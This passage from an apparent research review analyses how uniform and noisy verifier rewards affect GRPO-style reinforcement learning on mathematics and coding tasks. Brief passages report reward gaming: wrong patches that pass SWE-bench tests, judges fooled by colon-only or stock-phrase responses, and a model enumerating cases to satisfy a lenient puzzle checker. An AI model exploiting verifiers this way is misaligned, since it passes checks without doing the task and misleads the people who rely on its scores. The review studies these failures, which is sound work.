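They argue that these updates cause "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the task. To detect it, they checked which task in a batch made each piece of reasoning most probable. In a batch of 64 tasks, reasoning that ignores the task would match the right task only 1.56% of the time. A related measure of dependence on the task correlated moderately with final performance (+0.39), while measures of entropy correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. The problem doesn't arise in the same form without the extra terms, and Yoo and colleagues, for example, used no KL penalty.

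### Evidence that uniform rewards slow learning

The oldest direct evidence comes from the 2023 paper in which Razin and colleagues proved their bound on the gradient. They used PPO to fine-tune two very small, dated models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets from the GRUE benchmark. To measure the initial spread of rewards, they sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 inputs per dataset. Three datasets had many inputs with a low average reward and almost no spread: NarrativeQA (questions about a passage), ToTTo (one-sentence descriptions of tables) and CommonGen (sentences built from given words). Before fine-tuning, the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their outputs earned the same low reward.

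Reinforcement learning changed the average rewards of inputs with low initial reward variance less than those of other inputs. On NarrativeQA, an input's initial reward standard deviation had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in its average reward, compared with 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also performed worst relative to supervised fine-tuning on the datasets where low-variance inputs were most common. Another possible explanation was that training had failed to sample good outputs, even though the expected gradient was large enough to learn from.

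To rule out poor sampling as the cause, the researchers built classification tasks with only a few labels, so that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each example. They then gave each example a single correct label, worth a reward of 1, and gave every other label −1. For some examples, the model already gave the correct label a high probability. For the rest, nearly all of its probability was on labels worth −1. Reinforcement learning quickly solved the first group but failed to reach a high reward on the second in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning solved both. The result held for three combinations of model and data, two with images and one with text.

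The usual adjustments to PPO didn't help on NarrativeQA, one of the GRUE datasets. PPO reached an average training reward of 0.101 with its default settings, and less with each of three higher learning rates, three higher sampling temperatures and three strengths of entropy bonus. Supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO reached 0.537.

On some datasets, supervised training with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the training steps was enough for the later PPO stage to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. Some of that reward came from the supervised stage itself, but PPO also became more effective. On NarrativeQA, PPO added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after supervised training as it did without it, and the number of low-variance inputs fell considerably. The experiments covered only small and medium-sized models.

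#### A correlation across checkpoints

More recently, Zhang and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). At each checkpoint, they divided both test scores by the higher of the two. The resulting relative score had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of all-wrong problems.

This is weak evidence that all-wrong groups cause poor performance. A better model produces fewer all-wrong groups, so the correlation would appear even if those groups did no harm. The two versions of GRPO may also have differed in other ways that affected both numbers. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence, because successive checkpoints from one run are not independent. If one version had fewer all-wrong groups and better scores throughout, a plot of all the checkpoints would show a strong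 correlation, but it would still compare only two training runs.

#### Falling variability before a collapse

In agent training, the spread of rewards sometimes drops well before performance does. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three simple games and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated online shop. Each training step used 16 rollouts from each of eight starting positions. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a slippery grid, the standard deviation of the reward dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

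The timing differed in the other games. In Bandit, a choice between options with uncertain payoffs, the standard deviation was lowest around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until step 120. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both fell near step 10, so there was no early warning. An agent that has mastered a game and wins every time would also have a low standard deviation, and the Frozen Lake agent was performing near its best when the standard deviation fell. A drop may therefore mean that the agent has finished learning or that training is about to fail.

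A filtering experiment gives stronger evidence. At each step, the researchers trained only on the starting positions whose rewards had the highest standard deviation. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of positions extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO runs benefited only modestly. Filtering also reduces the amount of data in each update, so the higher variance may not explain the whole effect.

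### Cases where more signal made little difference

Reducing the number of uniform groups has had mixed results, which suggests that they may not be the main obstacle to learning. AERO, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, gives the model extra attempts at problems where every attempt so far has failed. It cut the share of all-wrong groups from 33.6% to 26.1% for the 1.5B mathematics model and from 24.4% to 17.8% for the 7B model. Average accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% for the 1.5B model (p = 0.28) and from 46.9% to 48.0% for the 7B model (p = 0.05). The gains were larger for a general-purpose 1.5B model, from 21.2% to 23.4%, and on programming problems, from 23.8% to 26.4%. AERO also discards some of the failed rollouts and changes how the advantage is calculated, so these gains can't be credited to the smaller share of all-wrong groups alone. The clearest benefit was that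 AERO used about half the compute.

Larger gradients did not guarantee much improvement either. In a separate test, the same researchers gave uniform groups nonzero advantages by changing only the baseline for those groups. The gradient became about 1.5 times as large, but average accuracy rose only from 31.8% to 32.2%.

Yoo and colleagues added stored rollouts from earlier mixed groups, making each update 50% larger. Two simple versions gave no consistent gain over ordinary GRPO, and at 4B they lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 and 1.8 points. The stored rollouts came from slightly older versions of the policy, which may have cancelled out the benefit of using more rollouts. A third version, which kept every new rollout in the update and favoured stored ones with large advantages, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The choice of rollouts therefore seems to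 matter as well as their number.

The share of mixed groups also doesn't predict how much a model will improve. In the ordinary GRPO runs, the 1.7B and 4B models had similar shares, 44% and 49%, but average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7B model and 10.4 points for the 4B model.

Training can break down even when every group in the update is mixed. Bian and colleagues remove uniform groups before calculating advantages, and they compared two ways of scaling the advantages with all other settings the same. When they divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the reward dropped sharply near step 280, and accuracy on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, fell below 5% during training. When they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, accuracy stayed above 10%. They attribute the difference to groups with very few successes. GRPO's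 division gave a lone success among 16 attempts an advantage of 3.75, about twice the largest value with batch scaling. Such large advantages changed the policy so quickly that clipping discarded much of the update.

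## How does a faulty verifier make rewards uniform?

A faulty verifier can give every attempt in a group the same reward when the attempts should have received different ones. How often this happens depends on the pass rate, how often the verifier makes each kind of error, and whether the errors occur at random across attempts or affect every attempt at a task.

### Error rates and the observed pass rate

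*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the true outcome of an attempt. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a wrong attempt earns a reward of 1, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that a correct attempt earns 0.

If the policy solves a task with probability p, the verifier rewards a fraction 1 − FNR of its correct attempts and a fraction FPR of its wrong ones. The observed pass rate is therefore

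q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + J × p, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that rewards wrong attempts more often than correct ones (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026). As p rises from 0 to 1, q rises only from FPR to 1 − FNR, a range of width J. If the error rates don't depend on the policy, ∇q = J∇p, so with a J of 0.05 the expected gradient is a twentieth of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

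Suppose the policy solves a task half the time and each group has eight rollouts. With a perfect verifier, the probability q that a rollout receives reward 1 is 0.5, and 0.8% of groups are uniform. If the verifier rejects 95% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, q is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the chance that all eight rewards are 0 is 0.975⁸, or 82%. If it instead accepts every correct answer and 95% of wrong ones, q is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975, and the chance that all eight rewards are 1 is also 82%, although the attempts are equally varied in all three cases.

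The next table gives the share of uniform groups for other pass rates, assuming that errors strike each attempt independently:

| Verifier | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 66.3% | 16.8% | 0.8% | 43.0% |
| Rejects 14% of correct answers | 70.4% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 12.9% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers | 81.7% | 43.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Rejects 95% of correct answers | 98.0% | 92.3% | 81.7% | 69.2% |
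| Accepts 30% of wrong answers | 3.8% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 56.0% |
| Accepts 95% of wrong answers | 67.8% | 72.1% | 81.7% | 96.1% |

False negatives do the most harm on hard tasks, where correct answers are already rare. At a pass rate of 0.2, a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers raises the share of uniform groups from 17% to 43%.

Verifier errors can also make uniform groups rarer, but the extra variation is mostly noise. On a task with a pass rate of 0.05, a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers leaves only 3.8% of groups uniform. Its rewards have a variance of q(1 − q) = 0.223, of which J²p(1 − p) = 0.023, about a tenth, reflects real differences in correctness. A large share of mixed groups therefore does not prove that the verifier works.

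GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes up for part of the lost signal. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/√(q(1 − q)). At a pass rate of 0.5, this gap is 2 with a perfect verifier. With a verifier that rejects 95% of correct answers, it is 0.32, whereas a twentyfold reduction would leave 0.1. The formula applies only to large groups because it uses the true mean and standard deviation of the reward. In the same example with eight rollouts per group, 82% of groups still contribute nothing.

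Knowing the verifier's error rates doesn't restore the training signal in these groups. Cai and colleagues show that replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J gives the correct reward on average, but if all eight rewards in a group are equal, they remain equal after the correction.

### Errors shared by a whole task

The channel model assumes that an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Cai and colleagues call this a deliberately lightweight abstraction and expect real errors to depend on the content of the answer as well. Errors of that kind can make the rewards in a whole group uniform. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct attempt at that task, and the group's rewards are all zero unless an attempt gives the same wrong answer.

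Suppose that 10% of the tasks in a data set have wrong answer keys and that the policy solves every task half the time. The average false-negative rate is then 10%. If the verifier rejected a random 10% of correct attempts, q would be 0.45 for every task and 1.0% of groups of eight would be uniform, barely more than with a perfect verifier. Because the errors are instead concentrated in the tasks with wrong keys, 10.7% of groups are uniform.

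The same thing happens whenever errors cluster by task. The chance of a uniform group, q^G + (1 − q)^G, is a convex function of q, so for a given average q, groups are uniform more often when q varies across tasks than when it is the same for every task.

Extra rollouts help only when the verifier's errors are random. If the verifier rejects 95% of correct answers at random, raising the group size from 8 to 64 lowers the share of uniform groups from 82% to 20%. If the answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer at either group size.

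Many verifier faults affect a particular form of answer, such as an interval or a fraction, and attempts at the same problem tend to share a form. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) tested whether errors therefore occur together, using 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave to mathematics problems. The correlation of errors within a group was 0.53, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with this correlation are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

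This probably overstates the verifier's role. Xin calculated the correlation from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, without human judgments of correctness, so we can't use it to cleanly separate the checker's mistakes from wrong answers. Xin also notes that pooling easy and hard problems would produce a correlation even if errors were independent within each problem. In the same data, 67.0% of groups were uniform under exact string matching and 64.8% under three more flexible checkers. Strict matching added only about two percentage points, and most of the uniform groups presumably came from problems that were too hard or too easy for the model.

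### Faults that push groups towards all zeros

In the simplest case, the reference answer is wrong. If the answer to a problem is 12 but the data set lists 21, the verifier rejects every correct attempt. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which rate individual steps of mathematical reasoning. They also report errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. These data sets differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but some of them are widely used. A reference can also be incomplete. In one study that the survey covers, 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were correct, and had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

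An answer checker can also fail to find the final answer. Many checkers look for a LaTeX box around it. If the model ends with "so the answer is 12" and no box, the attempt fails even if the reasoning is sound, and a model that never uses the box gets zero on every attempt. According to the survey, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

#### Strict matching

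Even when the checker has the answer, it may still fail to recognise it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be a false negative, so Xin didn't have to judge any answers.

The four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures are for the Math-Verify library, set to read either plain expressions or LaTeX. Its results under the two settings differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the default LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, adding a full stop after an accepted expression could make it fail.

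These percentages aren't direct estimates of false-negative rates during training, because models don't produce the rewrites in the proportions that Xin tested. Xin also tested each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four test sets differed. Excluding the 2,000 synthetic reference answers narrows the range to 57.5–88.3% and reverses the order of the two best checkers.

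Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers to 1,000 problems sampled from each of four mathematics data sets. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the reference, after confirming that it agreed closely with human graders on 1,000 examples. The checkers' precision was above 99%, meaning that almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was much lower. Gupta and Joshi summarize it as 0.86 to 0.93 on average for mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 for general science, where answers contain more words and units. For example, a rule-based checker may not recognize "180 minutes" as "3 hours".

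If a verifier with a recall of 0.86 made its errors at random, they would have little effect on tasks of medium difficulty, as the table of uniform groups shows. But a verifier that can't parse intervals rejects every correct answer to a problem whose solution is an interval. If all wrong rejections were of this kind and pass rates were equal across tasks, about one task in seven would receive only zero rewards. The real effect lies between these extremes and can't be determined from recall alone.

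Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. A checker that worked well when training began may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

#### Unstated requirements and crashes

In coding tasks, tests can require details that the prompt never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. Every correct fix that differs in that detail then fails. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks looked for such tests. Gupta and Joshi found that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. This figure covers any defect that makes a test reject correct code, and they give no separate rate for unstated requirements.

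A verifier may also crash or run out of time before it reaches a verdict. Xin's audit counted these cases separately from rejections. One checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and returned no verdict on the rest, which included every rewritten set and unreduced fraction. If a training program converts a missing verdict into a reward of 0, correct answers in these forms always fail. Unlike with strict matching, the comparison rule may be fine and only the parser may need fixing. If the program logs both rejections and missing verdicts as 0, the log doesn't show which one occurred.

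### TinyV and the supply of mixed groups

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied false negatives first in a data set and then in training. They used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to generate four answers to each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 answers that gave a final result in the required box. Two language models then regraded these, and the researchers counted an answer as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. About 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) met this condition. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found that 199 were correct.

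The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The model wrote more than a million answers, so the checker wrongly rejected less than 9% of them. But of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected answer, 42.1% had at least one correct answer among the rejections.

Differences in wording were the most common cause. For one problem, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model's answer was "odd". Formatting was second and notation third, as when the reference gives the interval (−∞, −5) and the model writes k < −5. Whitespace and punctuation were more common causes in Xin's audit, but Xin used artificial rewrites and different checkers.

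#### The effect during training

Xu and colleagues then trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, using eight rollouts per group. Prime Verifier supplied the rewards. Language models later regraded the same rollouts to show what accurate rewards would have been, but these grades didn't affect training.

On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong in 50% of groups, while the second grading did so in only 35%. So about 30% of the groups that Prime Verifier marked all wrong contained at least one correct answer. Some of these groups would have been all correct with accurate rewards, but the share of mixed groups was consistently higher under the second grading. The difference shrank later in training. By the end, roughly half the problems had produced at least one false negative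 (46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other).

The paper also includes a proof that false negatives make each training step smaller. The proof assumes that the gap between the success rates with and without false negatives stays the same from one step to the next. That may not hold in real training, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

#### The gain from repairing the rewards

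To recover the lost rewards, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to recognise false negatives. It sees an answer only after Prime Verifier has rejected it, and this adds about 6% to the training time. They then compared training with and without TinyV on 5,000 problems that they had chosen because the rule-based checker made false negatives on them. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks:

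| Model and verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Average accuracy rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. They support the claim that repaired rewards help with the kinds of problem that the old checker graded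 incorrectly, but they are much weaker evidence of better mathematics in general.

A separate experiment by Huang and colleagues gave a more encouraging result on that question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a more ordinary data set and added a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to re-examine the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Average accuracy on six standard benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer.

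Dropping the problems that are hard to check would avoid the errors, but it can also lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 problems with simple answers, and they scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than when they were trained on the harder problems with the uncorrected checker. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so their answer formats may not explain the whole gap.

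TinyV can only change a reward from 0 to 1, so it is well suited to correcting false negatives, but it adds a false positive whenever it wrongly overturns a rejection. Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV paper doesn't report how often this happens.

### Faults that push groups towards all ones

Weak tests, such as leap-year tests that use only the year 2024, accept unsound repairs. Once a policy has learned to pass them, its groups receive uniform rewards whether or not its repairs are sound. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this fault. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The original tests of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer set of tests rejected, but inspection found only about half of those samples to be wrong.

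An attacker that made repeated attempts found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for agents that repair real software. With one attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4%. These are the percentages of tasks with an exploitable gap in their tests. An ordinary policy that isn't looking for gaps would pass the tests with a wrong patch less often.

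Numerical tolerances can have the same effect. The SymPy-based checker in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. In a counting problem with the answer 12,000, an attempt that misses a single case would earn full reward. The checker accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but for any given problem it accepts either all of them or none, so the error affects every such attempt in a group alike.

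Another fault is a starting state that already satisfies the verifier. Suppose an office task asks the model to change a customer's address, but the database already contains the new one. A verifier that checks only the final record gives a 1 to every attempt that leaves the record alone, including one that does nothing. Audits of agent benchmarks also look for this fault, but the survey gives no rate for it. A similar fault in formal mathematics is the vacuous statement, whose assumptions contradict each other, so anything follows from them and an empty argument can pass. An audit of five benchmarks for the proof checker Lean produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and unprovable ones, for which every attempt gets a 0.

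#### Lenient judges

Language models used as verifiers often accept wrong answers, but this alone rarely makes a group's rewards uniform. One such model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, according to figures Gupta and Joshi cite from Cai and colleagues. If its errors were independent, eight attempts at a task the policy never solves would receive mixed rewards 96% of the time, and every difference in reward would come from verifier errors.

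A faulty judge gives a whole group rewards of one only if it makes the same mistake on most attempts. The survey describes judges that can do this because they approve responses containing only a colon. When responses were single symbols or stock opening phrases, the average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The highest rate was 95.1%, at which eight empty responses would all pass 67% of the time even if the judge's errors were independent. All of these models are now dated, and the survey found that larger judges are not reliably safer. If a policy discovers such a phrase, it harms training well before the policy's groups become uniform, because until then the phrase earns a higher reward than genuine but wrong attempts.

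### Which verifiers reject and which accept

These are some of the paired error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey, with J calculated from them:

| Verifier and material | Rejects correct | Accepts wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
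| Weak judge, science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones, but AceMath-7B-RM is a clear exception. Researchers tested it on artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

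Much of the pattern follows from how verifiers treat answers that their designers didn't anticipate. An answer checker rejects correct answers in forms that its rules can't match to the reference, while a test suite passes programs with mistakes that its tests don't catch. The exceptions fit this explanation. Tests that language models wrote to close loopholes often rejected the reference solution, which suggests that they required one particular version of correct behaviour. A fixed rule can be lenient if it checks something easier than the real goal. In a set of logic puzzles, the model was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether its predictions for the given cases were right. One model listed the cases instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

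The leniency of judges is harder to explain. Work on process reward models, which score each step of an argument, suggests that they respond partly to whether the reasoning looks good. When researchers trained a policy against one of these models and then rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

The balance between false negatives and false positives can also shift with the task and the policy. The survey describes a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. At a pass rate of 0.05, a false-negative rate of 49% would raise the share of groups of eight with uniform rewards from 66% to 81%. When the responses came from stronger models, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83%. These measurements come from fixed sets of responses,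 and nobody has yet shown the same shift during training for verifiers with reference answers.

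## What does a model learn when rewards vary but are wrong?

Suppose a verifier rewards each rollout by coin toss, regardless of what the policy wrote. The rewards vary as much as rewards of 0 and 1 can, so almost every task produces an update, but the updates are unrelated to correctness. Varied rewards are necessary for learning but not sufficient. What a policy learns from an unreliable verifier depends on how often the verifier errs and whether its errors follow a pattern the policy can learn to reproduce.

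### Random errors and the speed of learning

Rad and colleagues worked out how fast a policy learns when errors strike at random. For a single task with pass rate p, their equation is

dp/dt = η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here t is training time, η is the learning rate, σ = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and J is Youden's index. The ratio J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts. One factor of p(1 − p) converts this gap into a change in the logit of a correct answer, and the other converts that into a change in the pass rate.

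Every term except J is positive, so the pass rate rises towards 1 if J is above zero and falls towards 0 if J is below zero. If J is zero, the pass rate has no trend, although random sampling still moves it up or down. As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where the policy ends up. The researchers estimate that training needs about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. With a perfect verifier, the speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), so the policy learns 127 times faster at a pass rate of 0.5 than at 0.01.

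The derivation assumes large groups, small updates and error rates that depend only on whether a rollout is correct. It also assumes the policy already solves the task sometimes and training uses no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the pull towards the reference model eventually balances the reward. When J is positive, the pass rate then settles between the reference model's pass rate and 1, at a level that depends on J. Random errors can therefore lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

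To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per problem. They treated the verdict of the unit tests as the truth and reversed it at random, at rates they chose. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, on which the untrained model scored 12.8%:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
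|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction matched the sign of J in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the policies with noisy rewards would have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was far more complete than one would expect from such a small negative value. The researchers point out that a failing policy may write longer answers, and that their software gave a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

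Of the two settings with a J of 0.3, the one whose verifier errs only by rejecting correct answers scored about 1.3 points higher, or eight of the 594 problems. The paper links this difference to its formula for the last stage of training, but the formula predicts the opposite, because it gives faster convergence when there are no false negatives. The formula applies when accuracy is near 100%, and none of these policies got above 21%.

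The main equation explains the result. At a pass rate of 0.128, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for one that rejects 70% of correct answers. Dividing J by these values gives 0.68 and 1.56, so the policy should learn 2.3 times faster from the false negatives. With groups of eight, the factor falls to only about 1.25, because 73% of the groups are uniform under the verifier with false negatives and 9% under the one with false positives. The policy still learns less from false positives, even though they leave more than three times as many mixed groups. These factors are rough because the calculation treats every problem as equally hard.

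#### Reversing whole groups or single rollouts

The same error rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which rewards go wrong together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for answers that lacked a code block. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways and measured the final reward on 90 other problems with accurate tests:

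| Results reversed together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Reversing a whole group's rewards replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average update is 1 − 2f times what it would be without errors, or 80% at f = 0.1. Uniform groups stay uniform. Independent errors on individual rollouts can also create differences within uniform groups. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a 10% error rate, 57% of groups in which all eight rollouts failed would become mixed, and every difference in reward within them would be false. These false differences probably explain part of the gap in the table, although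 most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

As the rate of whole-group reversal increased, Qwen3-8B stayed within one point of the clean result up to 20%, lost about two points at 30%, and performed substantially worse from 40%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim a safe threshold. The code-block penalty stayed accurate throughout, so some of the improvement came from learning the format.

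Verifier errors can also affect all the correct rollouts in a group together, or all the wrong ones. If only one of these errors occurs, all the rewards become equal and the group provides no training signal. If both occur, all the advantages change sign. When each error occurs independently 20% of the time, 64% of mixed groups keep their advantages, 4% have them reversed and 32% become uniform. The average update is the same as if 20% of groups had their advantages reversed and the rest were unchanged, but its variance is half as large.

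In mathematics, policies have learned despite even more noise. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. The equation for J predicts the direction of learning better than how much performance drops.

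### Correcting the update for known error rates

A trainer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J. GRPO cancels this correction when it calculates the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Cai and colleagues therefore weight the rollouts directly by the corrected rewards instead of the usual advantages. This "backward" correction needs both error rates, and the weights become large and noisy when J is small.

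Their "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It gives each rewarded rollout a weight of FNR and each rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. With a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct rollout then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong rollouts, and the total probability of correct ones rises because probabilities add up to 1. The average update is J times the one a perfect verifier would give. Because the weights don't depend on the group, a group of eight rejected rollouts still produces an update, with the same drawbacks as any other baseline from outside the group.

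Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having TinyV recheck a random sample of the answers the rule-based checker rejected. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Letting TinyV overturn rejections without the correction gave a lower average than the rule-based checker for three of the four models. Using a language model as the only judge gave a lower average for all four, and left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7%, below its score of 12.6% before training.

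One of their tests contradicts the equation for J. The false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate was always 20%. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, so the policy should have improved slowly, but the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9%, even though both assume constant error rates. A given answer to a given problem always got the same verdict in this test, so the errors did not cancel out over time.

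### Wrong answer keys

Two papers on imperfect rewards have "good enough" and "destructive" in their titles, but their claims mostly concern different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. A wrong reference answer pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time the problem comes up.

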